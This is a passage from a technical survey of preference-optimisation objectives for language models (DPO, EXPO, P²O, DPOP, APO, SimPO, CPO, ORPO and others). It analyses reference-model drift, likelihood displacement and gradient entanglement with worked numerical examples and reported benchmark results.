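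Updating the reference model can also make earlier drift part of the baseline. If the policy has reached Q when it is copied, the new reference gives C a probability of 0.75, and the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is zero. This suits developers who think the original model is a poor reference. Bounding the distance from the original would require either a separate penalty or a limit on both the size and the number of updates.

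### EXPO's explicit objectives

Hu and colleagues object to how DPO uses the reference model on prompts where that model is already good. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the reference model already writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. DPO measures the gap between A and B relative to the reference model, so the gap starts at zero, and training widens it to match the 60% preference. At $\beta=1$ the trained policy writes A 69% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ almost 99%. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, f-DPO and related losses can't improve a policy on some prompts without making it worse on others where it was already ideal.

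Hu and colleagues' ideal policy reproduces the raters' preferences in proportion, so if 60% of raters prefer A to B, A gets 60% of the combined probability of A and B. Someone who wants the model to give its best answer every time would see raising that share to 99% as the purpose of training. Hu and colleagues accept that the right goal depends on the application.

They propose two losses under the name EXPO, which state the preference and the regularisation directly. The first adds a preference term and a drift term:

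$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The preference term is the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ with the reference model removed. The drift term is the forward KL divergence plus a constant. Estimating it requires samples from the reference model, which is frozen, so developers can generate them before training starts. The preference term is 0.223 for both P and Q, but the forward KL divergence is 0.18 for P and 0.84 for Q, so P has the lower loss.

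The second loss is a regression. Let $p_\theta$ be the policy's probability of the preferred response divided by its combined probability for the pair, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the same share under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\big(p_\theta-\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}-(1-\lambda)\big)^2\Big]$$

With many labels, the loss is lowest at a weighted average of the reference model's share and the raters' share. This loss depends on A and B only through their relative probability. P and Q both have $p_\theta=0.8$, so at $\lambda=0.5$ each has a loss of 0.0025. The second version of EXPO has an explicit target but constrains C no more than DPO does.

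Hu and colleagues prove that both versions of EXPO leave the reference model unchanged where it is already ideal, and move smoothly from the ideal policy to the reference model as $\lambda$ increases. The proofs assume Bradley–Terry preferences and pairs sampled from the reference model, and apply to exact minimisers of the loss. In a three-response test with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a very small $\lambda$, EXPO converged to those probabilities, while DPO, IPO and f-DPO put all the probability on the first response. Hu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH and on film reviews, and GPT-4 rated the EXPO models' answers better more often than those of the DPO and IPO models.

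### Clipped ratios

PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, also limits how far each update can go. It saves a snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$ of the policy and removes the incentive to change a response's probability further once that probability differs from the snapshot's by more than a set fraction. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to offline training with two methods, P²O and PKTO.

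P²O multiplies each of DPO's two scores, $\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)$, by the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for that response. It computes the gap between the two products twice, once with the ratios unclipped and once with them clipped to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and puts the smaller gap into the logistic loss. It also adds a KL penalty towards the reference model. PKTO has the same structure but uses KTO's reference point and weights. The main experiments used $\epsilon=0.15$ and took three steps on each batch before saving a new snapshot.

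Suppose a step in the two-answer example raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.3 and lowers the rejected one's by 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$ the scores become 0.43 and −0.23, and the ratios are 1.35 and 0.74. The gap is 0.75 without clipping and 0.69 with it, so the loss uses 0.69.

In P²O's loss as Liu and colleagues define it, clipping reduces the gradient once a response has moved too far but doesn't cut it to zero, unless the software also holds the score fixed. The clipped ratio multiplies a score that still depends on the policy, so a further change in the policy still lowers the loss. They say that clipping does cut the gradient to zero, which is true in PPO, where the ratio multiplies a fixed number.

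Their bound limits the KL divergence from the snapshot to about $\epsilon^2/(1-\epsilon)$, or 0.026 for $\epsilon=0.15$. It requires the ratio to stay within the clipping range for every response the policy can write, but they assume this only for responses in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains A and B but not C, and the snapshot gives A and B probabilities of almost 0.5 each and C one in a million. If A and B both fall by 15%, their ratios are still within the range, but C rises to 0.15 and the divergence is about 1.65.

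PKTO's penalty has a related problem because it uses the log-ratio of the dataset's preferred responses instead of a KL divergence on the policy's samples. For A, this log-ratio is +0.47 under P and −0.69 under Q, so the penalty is higher for P, even though P has drifted less.

Liu and colleagues trained three models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on 400 pairs from each of three datasets and tested them on 100. These are the results for GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH after training:

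| | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.0% | 1.13 |
| IPO | 48.7% | 0.87 |
| KTO | 52.7% | 2.76 |
| P²O | 54.7% | 0.87 |
| PKTO | 59.3% | 0.41 |

PKTO drifts little even though its penalty is weak, possibly because of clipping. Removing clipping from P²O while keeping the KL penalty raised the divergence to about 61. With clipping but no penalty, the divergence was 0.92, close to the full method's 0.79. The method was fragile, though, because taking five steps per batch instead of three also raised the divergence above 60.

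The accuracy figures are weak evidence. With 100 test pairs, the standard error is about five points. The paper ranks P²O and PKTO first and second in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in its table P²O scored below both DPO and KTO on the Orca dataset for the two larger models. The tests also measured ranking accuracy, not the quality of the text the models wrote, and the 2024 study of over-optimisation found no clear relationship between ranking accuracy and win rates.

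## Why the preferred response can become less likely

Under Policy Q in the three-response example, the preferred answer became half as likely, yet the DPO loss fell. The same can happen in the two-answer example. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's log-probability from −60 to −62 and the rejected one's from −12 to −20. The log-ratios are then −2 and −8, so the gap is still 6 and the DPO loss still 0.437. But the policy is now about a seventh as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer.

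In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset falls even as the loss falls. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. A loss that depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses allows this but doesn't require it, so the cause must be how an update to one response affects the other.

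### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g_w-g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the pair's weight. For a small step, each log-probability changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

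$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. The preferred response becomes more likely only if this inner product is below $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response becomes less likely only if it is below $\|g_l\|^2$.

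Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected one by $-4C$, so the gap widens by $3C$ while both fall. If the two norms were swapped, both responses would become more likely, which is also a failure when training is meant to stop the model from writing the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response, which would explain why both usually fall.

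Other losses multiply the two gradients by different factors, $d_w$ and $d_l$, and the conditions become

$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_w}{d_l}\|g_w\|^2\quad\text{and}\quad\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac{d_l}{d_w}\|g_l\|^2$$

A ratio $d_w/d_l$ above 1 makes it easier for the preferred response's likelihood to rise but harder for the rejected one's to fall. The last column of the next table uses the original example, with log-ratios of +4 and −2.

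| Loss | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO, IPO with summed log-ratios | 1 | 1 |
| SimPO, LN-DPO, IPO with averages | Rejected length divided by preferred length | 0.25 |
| KTO on split pairs | Depends on the weights and the distances from the reference point | 1 |
| DPO plus $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | $1+\lambda/(\beta\cdot\text{weight})$ | 3.8 for $\lambda=0.1$ |

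Yuan and colleagues argue that length normalisation makes the conditions easier to meet when the responses differ greatly in length, because the longer one tends to have the larger gradient. If the gradient's norm grew in proportion to length, a normalised loss would always meet both conditions. But if it grew only with the square root of length, normalisation would replace one failure with another. In the example, once the cosine between the gradients passed one half, DPO would raise the probability of the rejected answer, while a normalised loss would lower the probability of the preferred one.

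For KTO, they draw no general conclusion because developers tune its weights for each dataset. The ratio also changes during training. If both log-ratios in the example fell by 10 and the reference point stayed at 1, KTO would push the preferred answer up 1.3 times as hard as it pushed the rejected one down, which would offer some resistance to both falling together.

Training runs with Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries broadly matched the analysis. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell under DPO and R-DPO, and their per-token averages fell under SimPO and IPO. The preferred response became more likely under the losses that reward its likelihood directly.

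### The effect of shared text

Two responses to the same prompt often share words, which can make both responses less likely after training. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". The gradient for a token is larger when the token has a lower probability. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one, the upward push on its score is proportional to 0.1 and the downward push to 0.2. If the contexts are so similar that each push affects both equally, the score of "sentiment" falls in both responses.

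Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. With one-word responses, the preferred label became more likely. When both responses had the same ending after the label, it became less likely, and the fall was larger for a longer ending. The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in partly opposite directions, while the gradients of some shared words were almost identical. However, the measured gradients met the condition for the preferred response to become more likely even in the runs where it became less likely. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose, so the condition is more useful for explaining why the probability changes than for predicting the result of a given run.

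### Where the lost probability goes

Text shared by the two responses can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found that the preferred response also became less likely when each response was a single token. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO ten times, each time on a different single prompt. They recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during each run and averaged the results.

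| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

One explanation concerns the vectors a model uses to choose a token. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the score of any token whose vector points that way, whether or not its meaning is close to the preferred token's.

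A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Let the vectors be −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so a step of size 1 changes the scores by −1, −2 and +1. If the probabilities start at 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, in line with the preference label, but "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost.

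Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO raises the probability of the preferred response when both responses are single tokens, which seems to contradict these results. Their proof holds the hidden embeddings fixed, trains only the last layer and assumes that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embeddings change, as happens in ordinary training.

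For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition under which DPO makes the preferred response less likely, but it uses embeddings instead of gradients and needs only one pass of the model over the dataset. The researchers tested it by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the fall.

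### Training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

Using DPO to train models to prefer one refusal over another reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. As when a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the lost probability went to the opposite kind of answer.

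The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, using averages instead of sums so that length would not determine which pairs stayed. Training with DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

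This is strong evidence that displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect, but the setting was unusually prone to it because so many pairs contained two refusals. Razin and colleagues don't claim the failure is universal, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following.

### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the previous table was mostly benign. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability went to variants with a lower-case letter or a leading space.

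A fall in the preferred response's likelihood can look worse than it is because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, Im and colleagues found that most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if nothing else changes. If the model uses a different word at that point, its answers may be just as good. Im and colleagues suggest this explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely.

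Developers should sometimes want the preferred response to become less likely, such as when the model already writes better answers. They should not want this when the preferred response is close to ideal. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of answers from a much stronger model and human solutions to mathematics or coding problems. A solution to such a problem may be wrong if it differs in one step, so there are fewer good alternatives that could gain the probability the preferred response loses.

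A plot of the preferred responses' log-probability looks the same in all these cases, so developers have to sample from the trained model to find out what it writes instead.

### Remedies and their assumptions

| Remedy | Assumption | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term on the preferred response | The response is worth imitating | Can pull a strong model towards weaker data |
| DPOP | The response shouldn't fall below its reference probability | The same pull whenever the penalty is active |
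| APO-zero or APO-down | Developers know whether the preferred responses are better than the model's own | The wrong version can do serious damage |
| Filtering by CHES | Pairs with similar embeddings do more harm than good | Discards data |
| SLIME | The preferred response is worth imitating, and the rejected one is mostly sound text | Seven extra settings |

The likelihood term adds ordinary supervised training to DPO, with a coefficient $\lambda$. Its push on the preferred response doesn't shrink as the gap grows, while DPO's does. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 3.8 at a gap of 6 but about 400 at a gap of 60, where the loss is almost entirely supervised training.

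DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a response to DPO's poor performance on pairs with a small edit distance. In the notation used here, the version that Yuan and colleagues give is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\cdot\text{gap}-\lambda\max(0,-h_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

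With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, log-ratios of +4 for the preferred response and −2 for the dispreferred one give a penalty of zero, so the loss equals DPO's, 0.437. With log-ratios of −2 and −8, the penalty lowers the sigmoid's input from 0.6 to −0.4 and the loss rises to 0.913. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ is then 6, but it returns to 1 once the preferred response regains its reference probability.

Im and colleagues compared both remedies with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets.

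| | Before training | DPO | DPO plus likelihood term | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 (−2.8) | 20.1 (+3.9) | 18.2 (+0.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 (−3.3) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 15.9 (+1.4) |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 (−1.6) | 2.7 (−4.9) | 4.4 (+1.3) |

DPOP protected benchmark scores but did not improve win rate over the starting models. The likelihood term also protected Mistral's benchmark scores, but it ruined Llama's chat performance. Both remedies also made the models worse at ranking held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Llama ranked 74.7% of them correctly after DPO, 61.9% after DPOP and 37.7% with the likelihood term.

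Im and colleagues were testing a rival method, and different settings might have narrowed these differences. They attribute the results to both remedies raising the likelihood of the preferred response "unconditionally", which isn't accurate for DPOP. Another possible explanation is that weaker models wrote most of UltraFeedback's preferred responses, and the likelihood term trained Llama to imitate them. The same kind of term helped in the refusal experiment, where many of the preferred responses were refusals that the model had written itself.

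D'Oosterlinck and colleagues turn this consideration into a rule: use APO-zero if the preferred responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down if they are worse. The APO-down loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(s_w)-\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are again $\beta$ times the log-ratios. The first term lowers the probability of the preferred response, while the second widens the gap between the two responses. At the start of training, their effects on the preferred response cancel, so only the probability of the rejected response changes. In the original example, the downward push on the rejected response is about 20 times as strong as on the preferred one.

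The researchers tested the rule by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets. The table gives the best checkpoint's change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The average over all 18 checkpoints is in brackets.

| Preferred responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly from weaker models | +1.1 (−0.7) | +0.8 (−2.0) | +2.7 (+0.6) |
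| The better of two answers by the model itself | +4.0 (+0.6) | +4.7 (0.0) | +3.7 (+1.6) |
| The model's answers, revised by a stronger model | +0.6 (−1.7) | +7.7 (+2.9) | −1.1 (−5.2) |
| New answers from a stronger model | −5.0 (−6.9) | −1.7 (−2.7) | −6.5 (−12.5) |

The rule clearly predicts the better version in the first and third rows. The choice is less clear for the model's own answers, where APO-zero had the best checkpoint and APO-down the better average. In the last row, the preferred responses came from a stronger model, yet both versions made the trained model worse. Supervised training on those responses alone improved it by 2.5 at its best checkpoint. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame the many irrelevant differences between the responses in each pair, so knowing which responses are better isn't enough.

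The third row also complicates the case for filtering out similar pairs. The original and revised answers in that dataset shared more words than the paired responses in any other dataset. Training on them with DPO helped little, but APO-zero had its best result there. Sharing many words is not the same as having a high CHES score, but the comparison suggests that models can learn from similar pairs if the loss is designed to raise the preferred response's likelihood.

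SLIME, from Afanasyev and Iov, combines a likelihood term and a margin with a lower limit on the rejected response. Rejected responses often contain correct grammar and partly valid reasoning, and training that pushes all their tokens down may damage the model's general fluency. For each rejected token with probability $p_t$, SLIME therefore adds

$$0.1\,\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log p_t-1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

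This penalty is about 0.004 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 2.1 for one with a probability of 0.01. It also discourages low probabilities for tokens that should have them, such as the wrong digit in a calculation.

The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback, each starting from its own SFT checkpoint. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, with Arena-Hard in brackets.

| | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
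|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56 (7.5) | 4.92 (11.1) | 4.22 (7.6) | 5.49 (9.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 (32.1) | 5.30 (39.0) | 5.72 (25.8) | 5.93 (39.8) |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71 (7.6) | 5.15 (11.8) | 5.03 (0.7) | 6.15 (13.1) |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score for every model, but on Arena-Hard it differed from DPO by no more than about the reported errors. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's poor scores to a drop in the probability of the preferred responses. Each method used the same settings for all three models, so unsuitable settings could also explain SimPO's scores.

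Removing the likelihood term reduced Gemma's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any one part. Removing the limit on rejected tokens reduced it to 5.74. These results support keeping both parts for models of this size. Afanasyev and Iov didn't test larger models or other preference datasets.

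## Objectives that use no reference model

Without a reference model, SLIME limits how far the probabilities of both responses can fall. SimPO, CPO and ORPO also use no reference model. Their losses depend only on the policy's current probabilities, so developers don't need a frozen copy of the starting model, but the losses don't measure how far the policy has moved from it.

### What the score measures without a reference

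At the start of DPO training, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair has a gradient weight of one half. Without a reference model, the starting weight depends on which answer the model already favours. In the two-answer example, the starting log-probabilities are −60 for the 40-token answer and −12 for the 10-token answer. The table shows the starting weights if raters prefer the long answer, as they do in the example, and if they prefer the short one.

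| | Raters prefer the long answer | Raters prefer the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| DPO's formula without the reference, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.646 | 0.354 |

If raters prefer the shorter answer, a loss that compares summed log-probabilities without a reference model is already low before training begins, mostly because shorter answers tend to have higher sums. There is a case for leaving out the reference, because users see what a model writes and not how much it has changed. SimPO reduces the length problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, but its score still doesn't measure how much the model has changed.

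Removing the reference also changes where training settles. Suppose 64.6% of raters prefer the long answer, and the starting model gives it a log-probability 48 below the short answer's. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ settles once the difference (long minus short) has risen by 6, from −48 to −42. Without the reference, training settles when the difference reaches +6, a rise of 54. The coefficient $\beta$ still affects how far apart the two log-probabilities end up, but it no longer controls how strongly training penalizes movement away from the starting model.

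### How far SimPO is DPO with a constant reference

Hu and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with the reference probability set to a constant, plus a margin and length normalisation. The first part of this description is easy to check. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=c$ for every response, the constant cancels:

$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log c\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log c\big]=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

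Putting the same constant into the RLHF penalty shows what $\beta$ now controls:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log c\big]=-H(\pi)-\log c$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability more evenly, so the objective now rewards variety instead of penalizing drift. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and they are equally good. With the starting model as reference, the optimal policy stays at 0.8 and 0.2. With a constant reference, it moves to 0.5 and 0.5, even though raters did not prefer B to A.

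With a constant reference and a realistic number of possible responses, the optimal policy would almost always produce nonsense. There are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, and nearly all of them are nonsense. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward 5 points lower makes a response only about $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely, which is too little to offset their number. SimPO's good results must therefore depend on starting from a good model and stopping before the policy moves too far, not on solving the RLHF objective with a constant reference.

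Length normalisation also undermines the reading of SimPO as DPO with a constant reference. SimPO is the same as length-normalised DPO if the reference gives every token the same probability, such as 1 in 50,000, because the reference's average log-probability per token is then equal for all responses. But such a reference makes long responses far less likely than short ones, so it isn't constant over whole responses. With this reference, ordinary DPO, which sums the log-ratios, would give a gap of about 283 instead of −42 in the two-answer example. Averaging also breaks the link to the RLHF objective, as it does for length-normalised DPO.

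Subtracting the offset $\gamma$ is like using a reference model that favours the preferred response by $\gamma/\beta$ per token in every pair. No real reference model could do this, because its probabilities would have to depend on the preference labels.

### CPO: a uniform reference and a likelihood term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Supervised training on human translations limits a model to their quality, and they found this limit was already too low. An automatic quality scorer rated the output of their starting model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, above the human translation for 73% of sentences translated into English. They therefore collected translations of each sentence from ALMA, GPT-4 and a human, and used two automatic scorers to choose the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. Many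 of the rejected translations were good but slightly flawed.

The CPO loss combines DPO's formula without the reference and ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)+\ell_w\Big]$$

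Xu and colleagues justify dropping the reference with a theorem. If the reference is an ideal policy that exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, the DPO loss is no larger than the loss with a uniform reference, up to a constant. This assumption makes the reference the policy that training aims to reach, rather than the one it starts from, as is usual.

The theorem is weak support, because a similar bound holds for any frozen reference. Let $b$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the reference's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. Removing the reference raises the sigmoid's input by $b$, and the logistic loss never falls by more than its input rises. The DPO loss for the pair is therefore at most the reference-free loss plus $\max(0,b)$, a term that training can't change. The bound can also be very loose, so minimising it doesn't ensure that the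 DPO loss is near its minimum. In the two-answer example, $b=-4.8$, the DPO loss is 0.437 and the bound is 4.215.

The likelihood term comes from a limit on the KL divergence between the distribution of preferred responses and the policy. Only one part of this divergence depends on the policy, $-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)]$, which is the supervised loss. The term keeps the policy near the preferred data, which may be far from the starting model.

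In the example at $\beta=0.1$, the preference term has a sigmoid input of −4.2, the same as any summed score without a reference, and a loss of 4.215. The likelihood term adds 56 to the loss, or 1.4 if the software averages it over tokens. When it is summed, its gradient on each token of the preferred answer is about ten times as large as the preference term's.

Xu and colleagues trained on about 22,000 pairs for one epoch and updated only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model. The next table gives average quality scores from one of the two scorers used to select the training pairs.

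| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Supervised training on preferred translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| CPO with artificially damaged translations as the rejected ones | 83.13 | 82.18 |

Using the same scorer for selection and evaluation could have favoured CPO, but human judges also rated the CPO model higher. On 400 translations from Chinese, they gave it an average of 5.16 out of 6, compared with 4.86 for the starting model.

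Comparing CPO with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reference model, because CPO also adds a likelihood term. Removing either the preference term or the likelihood term from CPO lowered its scores, and adding the likelihood term to DPO improved DPO significantly. At least some of CPO's lead therefore comes from supervised training.

The last row of the table may show the effect of giving little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The researchers damaged the translations in that row by deleting and swapping words. A good translation model would already assign such text a low probability, so many pairs could have had a small weight from the start.

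CPO's summed log-probabilities suit translation, where two versions of a sentence are usually about equally long. On chat data, Meng and colleagues found that CPO models wrote longer answers than SimPO models in most settings. The average difference in their tables is about a quarter on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. (They put it at 50% in the text, which matches only Mistral-Instruct.)

### ORPO: preference training during SFT

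Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed ORPO to combine SFT and preference training in one stage. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, the rejected responses became more likely too. SFT teaches the general style of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share, and it has no term that lowers the probability of a bad answer, so ORPO adds a mild one.

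The method takes the length-normalised probability $\bar\pi_\theta$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and converts it to odds:

$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P}{1-P},\qquad P=\bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds of the preferred and rejected responses. In the two-answer example, both answers have an average log-probability of −1.4 per token, so both have $P=e^{-1.4}\approx0.247$ and odds of 0.327. Their log odds ratio is zero, so the odds-ratio term is ln 2, about 0.693. With the SFT loss averaged over tokens and $\lambda=0.1$, the total loss is $1.4+0.069=1.469$.

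ORPO's odds, like SimPO's score, describe a typical token rather than the whole response. Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to write the response than not to, but this is true only for a one-token response. The policy's chance of writing the 40-token answer is $e^{-56}$.

Taking odds instead of probabilities multiplies the gradient of each average log-probability by $1/(1-P)$. This factor is 1.33 in the example and 10 when $P=0.9$. It grows with the likelihood, although the paper describes it as amplifying gradients when the likelihood is low. At $\lambda=0.1$, the odds-ratio term pushes the two averages in the example apart with a strength of 0.066, while the SFT term pushes the preferred response up with a strength of 1. ORPO is therefore mostly supervised training, which strongly protects the preferred response from becoming less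 likely.

The argument for using odds is that the rejected response's probability doesn't have to fall as far to lower the loss by the same amount. If the preferred response has $P=0.5$, a log probability ratio of 1 requires the rejected response's probability to fall to 0.184, while a log odds ratio of 1 requires it to fall to 0.269. Hong and colleagues worry that stronger suppression would damage a model still learning the basics of the task. The difference is small for less likely responses. If the preferred response has $P=0.247$, the two figures are 0.091 and 0.108.

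In a run with $\lambda=1$, the rejected responses became less likely while the preferred ones rose about as much as in plain SFT, so the added term worked as intended. A reward model then compared ORPO's answers with those of models trained with SFT followed by DPO:

| | Anthropic-HH, ORPO win rate | UltraFeedback, ORPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
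| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO's advantage grew with model size, but three small models are too few to establish a trend. The evidence from larger models is harder to use because the researchers couldn't evaluate Llama-2 7B's outputs after SFT and DPO, which suggests a problem with that baseline. ORPO models also gave more similar answers than DPO models when asked the same question repeatedly. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, where 1 means identical answers.

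Meng and colleagues got better results by starting ORPO from an SFT model, so the single stage may cost some quality.

### What limits drift instead

Meng and colleagues tracked the KL divergence from the starting model while training Mistral-Base. They describe SimPO's divergence as reasonably small, even though its loss does not penalise drift. Increasing $\beta$ reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, more sharply for DPO.

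Although SimPO has no reference model, $\beta$ still affects drift, because a larger $\beta$ makes the loss flatten sooner once a pair is ranked correctly. If the preferred response's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's and $\gamma=0$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.54 at $\beta=2$ and 0.07 at $\beta=10$.

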